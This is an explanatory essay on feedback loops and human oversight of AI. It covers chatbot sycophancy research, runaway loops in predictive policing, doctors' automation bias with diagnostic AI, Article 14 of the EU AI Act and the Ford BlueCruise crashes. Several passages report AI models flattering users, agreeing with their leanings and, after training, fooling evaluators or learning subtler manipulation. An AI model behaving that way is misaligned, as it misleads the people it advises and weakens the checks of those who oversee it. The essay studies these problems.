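Dropping user ratings wouldn't remove sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, including preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On three tests of sycophancy, every model scored at least 92% as high before preference training as it did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

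These were small models trained on different data, so the results don't show what live ratings did to GPT-4o. The results are still consistent with OpenAI's account, since ratings could amplify a habit a model had already learned from example answers.

For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored sycophancy directly and used the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model on a fixed set of messages. In a random sample of replies to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Because OpenAI trained the model to do well on this kind of score, an outside measure would be more convincing.

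Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no general decline in sycophancy. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. In each message, the user faced a decision and leaned one way. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. The decisions came from economics experiments, so OpenAI's improvement may be real for ordinary chats but not extend to this kind of advice.

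Users don't seem to want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Users may still penalise a company that reduces flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how agreeable to be. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right in the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary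 one. Satisfaction with the sycophantic versions was no higher than with the ordinary one.

The accuracy test and the discussions were separate, and the instructions changed both the model's tone and how readily it disagreed. Participants may have disliked its tone, which a designer could improve without making the model less accurate. Until someone tests that, a company that relies on ratings has little reason to change how flattering its assistant is.

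The harm depends on what people ask about. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The chatbot's advice was slanted but contained useful information, and it improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices almost no closer together.

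Flattery seems to do more harm in personal conflicts. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. Those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted it more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison group used an AI instructed to be the opposite of sycophantic, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

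### When a system's decisions determine its data

Ratings mislead because some of them are mistaken. Another kind of feedback loop can mislead even when every record is accurate, because the system's decisions determine what gets recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop in software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police officers.

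The model is an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends an officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. A district with more balls therefore gets more visits and more chances to gain balls, while crime in the other district goes unrecorded.

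Let s be district B's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or B uncovers a crime. Then, on average,

B's share of new records = sb ÷ [sb + (1 − s)a].

If the districts have equal crime rates, this simplifies to s, so the new records repeat the software's initial split, however wrong it was. If b is even slightly larger than a, B's share of the new records always exceeds s, so s keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the software would eventually send every patrol to the district with the 11% rate.

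The table shows the first few rounds, assuming that each round has 100 patrols, that 20% of patrols in A and 30% in B uncover a crime, and that each district starts with 10 records. Assigning patrols in proportion to crime would send 60 of the 100 to B. The last column applies a correction the researchers propose.

| Round | Patrols in A and B | New records in A and B | Total records in A and B | Patrols in B with the correction |
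|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 10 and 15 | 20 and 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 and 56 | 9 and 17 | 29 and 42 | 54 |
| 3 | 41 and 59 | 8 and 18 | 37 and 59 | 56 |
| 4 | 38 and 62 | 8 and 18 | 45 and 78 | 57 |
| 11 | 30 and 70 | 6 and 21 | 91 and 219 | 59 |

By round 4 the software is sending B more patrols than it should, and nothing in its data can stop the number from rising. B gets about 84 patrols after 100 rounds and about 92 after 1,000. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, the correct share for the busier of two districts was 56.7%, but the urn model moved towards sending all patrols there.

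Residents' crime reports reduce the error because they reach the police wherever the patrols are. If reports and discoveries counted equally in this example, B's share would settle at about 65%, which is closer to the correct 60% but still too high. The software can correct for this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. When B gets 70% of patrols, the software discards 70% of the crimes officers discover in B and 30% of those they discover in A. This wastes data, and it works only if discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is often skewed.

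A breast-screening programme could create the same loop if it left low-scoring scans unread and retrained its software only on the cancers that radiologists found. People who dislike flattery may stop using a chat assistant that flatters them, and the remaining ratings would then come from people who like flattery.

### What each remedy costs

Auditing a random sample addresses both kinds of loop, because neither the users' reactions nor the system's decisions affect which cases an auditor sees. In the example of 1,000 answers, an audit of 200 would find about 20 errors, including 12 that users had missed. The estimated error rate would usually fall between 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to show that 96% approval is misleading. But the company would need to check about 15,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 10% to 11%.

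A random sample can also miss rare failures, such as cancers among low-scoring breast scans. Companies therefore also test on difficult cases, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on those cases don't represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling ordinary use. Neither method helps if auditors are as easy to fool as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, so auditors need access to sources and more time than a user has.

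Measuring delayed outcomes can expose errors that people missed at first. An airline's records would show that a booking never went through, and a program might crash a week after its author approved it. But the company has to wait, link records and protect users' privacy, and it learns of some outcomes late or never, as when a carmaker doesn't hear promptly about a crash. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could still reward flattery, since the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment wanted to return to the AI that had flattered them.

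A company can also ask users separately whether they liked an answer and whether it was right. This is easy to do, but fewer people will answer two questions than one, and the second answer is useful only from someone who can check. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only about correctness and paid them for accuracy, yet the model still fooled them more often after training. It is better to check correctness with a test, an expert or a document, and use approval only to choose between answers that pass, so that a wrong answer can't beat a correct one by being more popular. This doesn't help with questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a partner, and an automated judge can also miss problems. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

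Staged release limits how many people a bad version reaches. OpenAI tried the April update on a small group first, but then rolled it out to all users in about a day. A stage is useful only if the company decides beforehand what result would stop the release, and if that result measures something other than user approval. By September 2026, OpenAI required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it, and then restricted its use inside the company for a period, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Each stage delays improvements as well as faults, and a small one may include too few vulnerable users to reveal harm to them. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, even a trial with 1% of users would have reached five million people a week.

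A company can roll back an update only if it has kept the previous version ready to run and someone notices the fault. OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was blatant, but a version that made its errors slightly more convincing might have stayed in use for months. Restoring the old model also doesn't help users who have already acted on the faulty model's advice, so the company would have to contact them, if it can identify them.

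## Doctors checking AI advice that is sometimes wrong

Hospitals that adopt diagnostic AI rely on doctors to catch its errors. Doctors usually know enough to do this, unlike chatbot users, who often approve wrong answers because they lack the knowledge to spot the mistake. Researchers test how well doctors catch errors by planting some in the AI's advice and counting how many the doctors correct.

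### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In a German experiment, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers told the participants that the system had scored 96% in validation, then made it fail in steps. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with the image of a different heartbeat, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

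| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58% |

In the first ten recordings, participants would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer. After that, they corrected some of the errors but would have done better without the AI. A system that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question is useful to anyone who notices, because reversing its answers gives a perfect score. But after the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

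Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to resist bad advice better, but it did no better overall. In the last ten recordings it got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, chance could explain this gap, so judging first may not have been harmful. But the participants who judged first had given better answers before they saw the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not decline during the experiment, and in the last block they replaced so many correct answers with the AI's wrong ones that their final answers were little better than guessing.

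Participants' confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though those answers were as good as before. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system can conclude either that the system is failing or that they are bad at interpreting heart sounds. Participants were not told which answers were right, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's.

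Feedback might not have been enough for doctors to notice an AI's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed doctors the results of a treatment for a fictitious disease, in patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to it. In one of the two experiments, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors still failed to see that the labels were wrong, according to Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026).

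The heart-sound task left out most of what a doctor would use to settle a doubt, such as examining the patient or ordering an ultrasound. A real system is also unlikely to drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A smaller or intermittent fault would probably be harder to notice, particularly for a tired, busy doctor.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

Training doctors to question AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got unaltered suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate errors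 in three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% in the group given only sound advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both groups had sound advice on three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

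An earlier study of mammography had a more striking result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

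| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures overstate the danger to patients, because a wrong category doesn't always change what happens next, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use. The errors may come partly from where readers look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer, and they spent less time looking at those cases.

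A hard case can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way, so a shared wrong answer doesn't prove that the doctor copied the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors made the AI's mistake with and without seeing its advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. So most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

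The same software raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62% to 75%. One author works for the company that makes the software, and doctors in the comparison group weren't allowed to look anything up.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. They did barely better than chance. That rules out wholesale copying, but the test would not detect a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty.

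### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. PRAIM used a form of cognitive forcing, since its software warned radiologists only after they had judged a scan.

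The best-known test with AI used photographs of meals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The first column is calculated from the other two.

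| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

With forcing, people's success rate on meals where the AI was wrong more than tripled, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. They also seem to have followed good advice slightly less often, so their overall accuracy barely changed. On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy when the AI is right less than about 80% of the time, though small errors in the averages would change that threshold a lot. Participants trusted and liked the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its errors best, which gives companies a reason to leave forcing out.

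One likely reason that forcing helped with meals and not with heart sounds is that people could check the meal. When the simulated AI missed the pasta, the pasta was still visible in the photograph. A doctor who disagrees with the AI about a faint murmur can only replay the same ambiguous recording. Judging first makes the disagreement obvious, but the doctor still needs a way to find out which judgement is right. The studies also made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of forcing and compared them with advice that came with an explanation, whereas Schlicker and colleagues tested only the order of two judgements, with a system that they had described as 96% accurate.

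Other studies also conflict on whether doctors should form their own view before seeing the AI's. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no clear advantage to judging first in a trial of 70 American doctors. The doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when a customised version of GPT-4 gave a second opinion, and 85% when it gave the first. The overall difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

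In that trial, doctors who judged first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI often repeated them, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had.

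In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's list of diagnoses affects the AI's list, using 21 configurations of eight models. When the doctor's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the AI's list became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A list that included the correct diagnosis helped every model, partly because the models could copy the answer. A designer can keep the two opinions independent by having the AI answer from the case alone and withholding its answer until the doctor has finished.

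### A warning light from other models

Forcing requires extra thought on every case, including the many in which the advice is sound. A designer could instead direct that effort to the doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a traffic light with a numerical rating. The rating was an average of the ratings from three language models of different families.

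The doctors with the traffic-light rating scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They also received the benchmark figure, so the trial can't show which of the two helped. The rating seems more likely, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't show doctors which cases had wrong advice.

The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Errors that models make on their own overlap more. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and two leading models the same 3,957 questions. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's.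 If all four models misread a rare disease in the same way, the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis. Before relying on the light, a hospital should test it on mistakes the AI made on its own.

### When a pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Pairs tended to beat both when the human was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved models like today's, and the AI is now more often better than the human.

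A little arithmetic shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. The pair's accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

(1 − a)c > ad.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor checking its advice improves on its results only if the share of its errors she corrects is more than nine times the share of its right answers she spoils. Even if she catches every error, she makes the results worse if she spoils more than one right answer in nine. In the first ten heart-sound recordings, where the AI made one mistake, participants must have gone against between 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how many of them caught the mistake.

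According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, critics conclude from such results that a human reviewer adds noise wherever the AI consistently does better. That follows if all errors matter equally, but in medicine they rarely do. The best evidence for human review comes from a task where the AI's errors could have killed someone.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI's recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion) and 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued against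 their decision, they changed their minds only 5% of the time.

If stopping a safe dose did as much harm as missing an unsafe one, review at these rates would be worthwhile only when more than 26% of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. If missing an unsafe dose did 20 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, review would be worthwhile when more than 1.7% were unsafe. The true difference in harm could be even larger, since a doctor who stops a safe dose can usually prescribe another safe one.

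These doctors had some advantages over the heart-sound participants. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. Each doctor had also chosen a dose before seeing the recommendation, so judging first may work well when the error is large. Unsafe recommendations still shifted the doctors' own doses about as far as safe ones did.

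People can also improve on advice by adapting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested difficult cases in which both the AI and the doctors often chose poorly. Doctors who saw the AI's recommended treatment made better decisions than they would have by always following it. Flawed advice brought no benefit when it was presented in other ways.

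Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people correct fewer of an AI's errors when they see its advice first. Their raters were paid online workers, and many of the questions were about whether an AI had behaved safely. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, but raters who saw a list of its candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Collecting the two opinions separately preserves the corrections that people make unaided, but someone then has to choose between the opinions when they differ. Software built to choose did slightly worse on average than relying only on the more accurate source. German breast screening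 sends such disagreements to a consensus conference, which works because disagreements are few and specialists are available.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

A doctor can correct an AI only while she can still do the work herself, and Bainbridge warned that such skill fades without practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had begun to use AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to mark possible adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

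In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres' records include 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, so the doctors may have become more rushed. Nobody assigned patients to AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first. That suggests a change in patients or workload, although doctors becoming less attentive would also explain it.

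Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark something, in which case a few weeks of unaided work might restore their detection rate. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and test all of them unaided at intervals. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent judgement on each case might preserve skill, though examinations would take longer. That would be a reason for doctors to judge each case before seeing the AI's advice even where doing so doesn't improve their immediate decisions, but the experiment was too short to test whether it preserves skill.

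### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes emergency triage software and many medical devices. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and specifies others for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

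Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters evidently knew that a person with the power to object may not use it.

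The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as triage and hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The heart-sound participants had much of what the article lists. They knew the system's training data and stated error rates, had instructions for reading its displays, and could override every answer. Most still didn't notice when the system failed completely. This was an incomplete test of the list, because nobody had told them to watch for malfunctions. The Pakistani doctors had learned to evaluate AI output critically, which is about as much awareness as a hospital could expect to provide, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Both results suggest that a provider could supply everything on the list without getting effective oversight.

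Article 14 also sets no minimum for how well the person and the system must perform together. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards: the pair should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did no better than the AI alone while it was working well, and worse than a person alone once it was failing. A provider could test a product against both standards before selling it, by planting errors in realistic cases and comparing the results of doctors using the AI, doctors working without it, and the AI alone.

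The article does not require the treating doctor to do all the overseeing, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice a malfunction because they can look at many cases together. Suppose a hospital checks 20 random cases against a reliable test, such as a heart ultrasound, and investigates if the AI got five or more wrong. An AI that is right 90% of the time would trigger a needless investigation about 4% of the time. If its accuracy had fallen to 60%, the check would catch the decline about 95% of the time, whereas only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted. The audit would come too late for patients who had already received wrong results, so the hospital would still want doctors to stop the errors they can recognise, such as a dangerous dose.

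## Ford BlueCruise and the driver who must watch it

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation (Level 2) system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must still watch the road. A driver supervising the car at 75 mph may have only a few seconds to check what it is doing, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis usually has time to check it. Often the driver also has no sign that anything needs checking.

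In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode ran into stopped vehicles at highway speed, eight days apart, and three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from data the cars recorded.

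### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Investigators never learned why, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A woman driving ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes in time.

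The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, in a 70 mph zone, and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away. Police saw no sign that he was intoxicated. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and he told officers, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The spot was dark and on a curve, so an approaching driver could see the Elantra from about 524 feet away. A car covers that distance in about five seconds at 71 mph, or nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. Another car swerved around the Elantra just before the crash and may have blocked the Ford driver's view for part of that time.

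The Ford, with a 23-year-old woman at the wheel, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. Investigators estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. An image from the Ford's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators couldn't examine the phone itself, so the NTSB describes phone use only as likely.

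### Why the cars didn't brake

Ford knew about this error mode. Its representatives told investigators that they wouldn't expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The system combines radar with a camera. Radar is good at measuring speed, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports, which are stationary too. A car that braked hard for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it, so the system brakes only when it is highly confident that the object is a hazard.

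In Philadelphia, the system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. Its confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

BlueCruise also uses adaptive cruise control, which slows the car when it catches up with slower traffic. Ford designed this function so that above 65 mph it ignores any stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, again because of false positives. The owner's manual doesn't mention this rule. It warns that the car may not detect unlit vehicles at night, but gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles ahead, including stationary ones.

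Safety ratings wouldn't have alerted a buyer either. When Ford built these cars, the main American and European testing programmes drove towards a stopped vehicle at no more than about 50 mph, and the Mach-E did well. A US rule that takes effect in September 2029 will require new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph they will have to brake, but the rule doesn't specify by how much. Even late braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance a 62 mph car needs to stop. In a study of past crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

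### What the camera counts as attention

BlueCruise can't be relied on to stop for a stationary vehicle at these speeds, so the driver is the fallback. A camera on top of the steering column checks whether the driver is watching the road. It tracks the eyes and head, estimates the direction of gaze, and assigns it to a zone such as the windshield, the central screen or the instruments. The driver counts as attentive only when their gaze is in the windshield zone.

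After five seconds of looking away from the road, the driver gets a warning on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops. But the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects even a 0.2-second glance at the windshield.

The driver in San Antonio received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The table shows where he looked in the last five seconds.

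| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Five-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | Reaches at least 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Restarts |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | Reaches 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Restarts |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | Reaches 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Restarts |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, while the car travelled about 440 feet. The timer never got near five seconds, and the software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Each recorded glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum in federal guidelines for in-car devices. The danger came from the combined length of the glances, which Ford's timer didn't measure.

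Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, gives its top ratings only to cars that monitor accumulated glances away from the road. Its protocol calls for a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The car should therefore warn a driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for 2.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2, because the looks at the road are too short to reset it.

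| Time elapsed | Total time looking away | Ford's rule | Euro NCAP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.8 seconds | No warning | No warning |
| 9 seconds | 8.4 seconds | No warning | No warning |
| 10.6 seconds | 10 seconds | No warning | Warning |
| 30 seconds | 28 seconds | No warning | Warning already given |

At 75 mph, this driver would travel more than half a mile in 30 seconds, look at the road for two seconds of that time, and get no warning from Ford's system.

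It is less clear that the European rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The last warning came after the driver had looked away for either five or eight seconds, so a three-second limit would have triggered it two or five seconds earlier. But he had already gone back to the screen after two warnings, and he might have done so again. Requiring a two-second look at the road seems more useful, because a driver who looks that long has a better chance of noticing a stopped car. Very short looks are unreliable when hazards are rare. In one experiment the NTSB cites, people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

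In Philadelphia, the system classified the driver's gaze as directed at the windshield for all of the last five seconds before the crash. To find out whether she could have been looking at a phone, investigators put a test driver in a parked Mach-E and copied her position. The camera sits below the top of the steering wheel and points at the driver's face, so it can't detect an object held between the wheel and the windshield. When the test driver looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the software classified him as looking through the windshield. The test used only one driver, a man three inches taller than the woman, but it confirmed that the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road.

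Even perfect gaze tracking would miss other kinds of inattention. Ford's camera isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from unsteady steering, but it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering. Drivers can also look straight at a hazard and do nothing because they expect the car to handle it, as one study cited by the NTSB found.

### Speed, work zones and emergency braking

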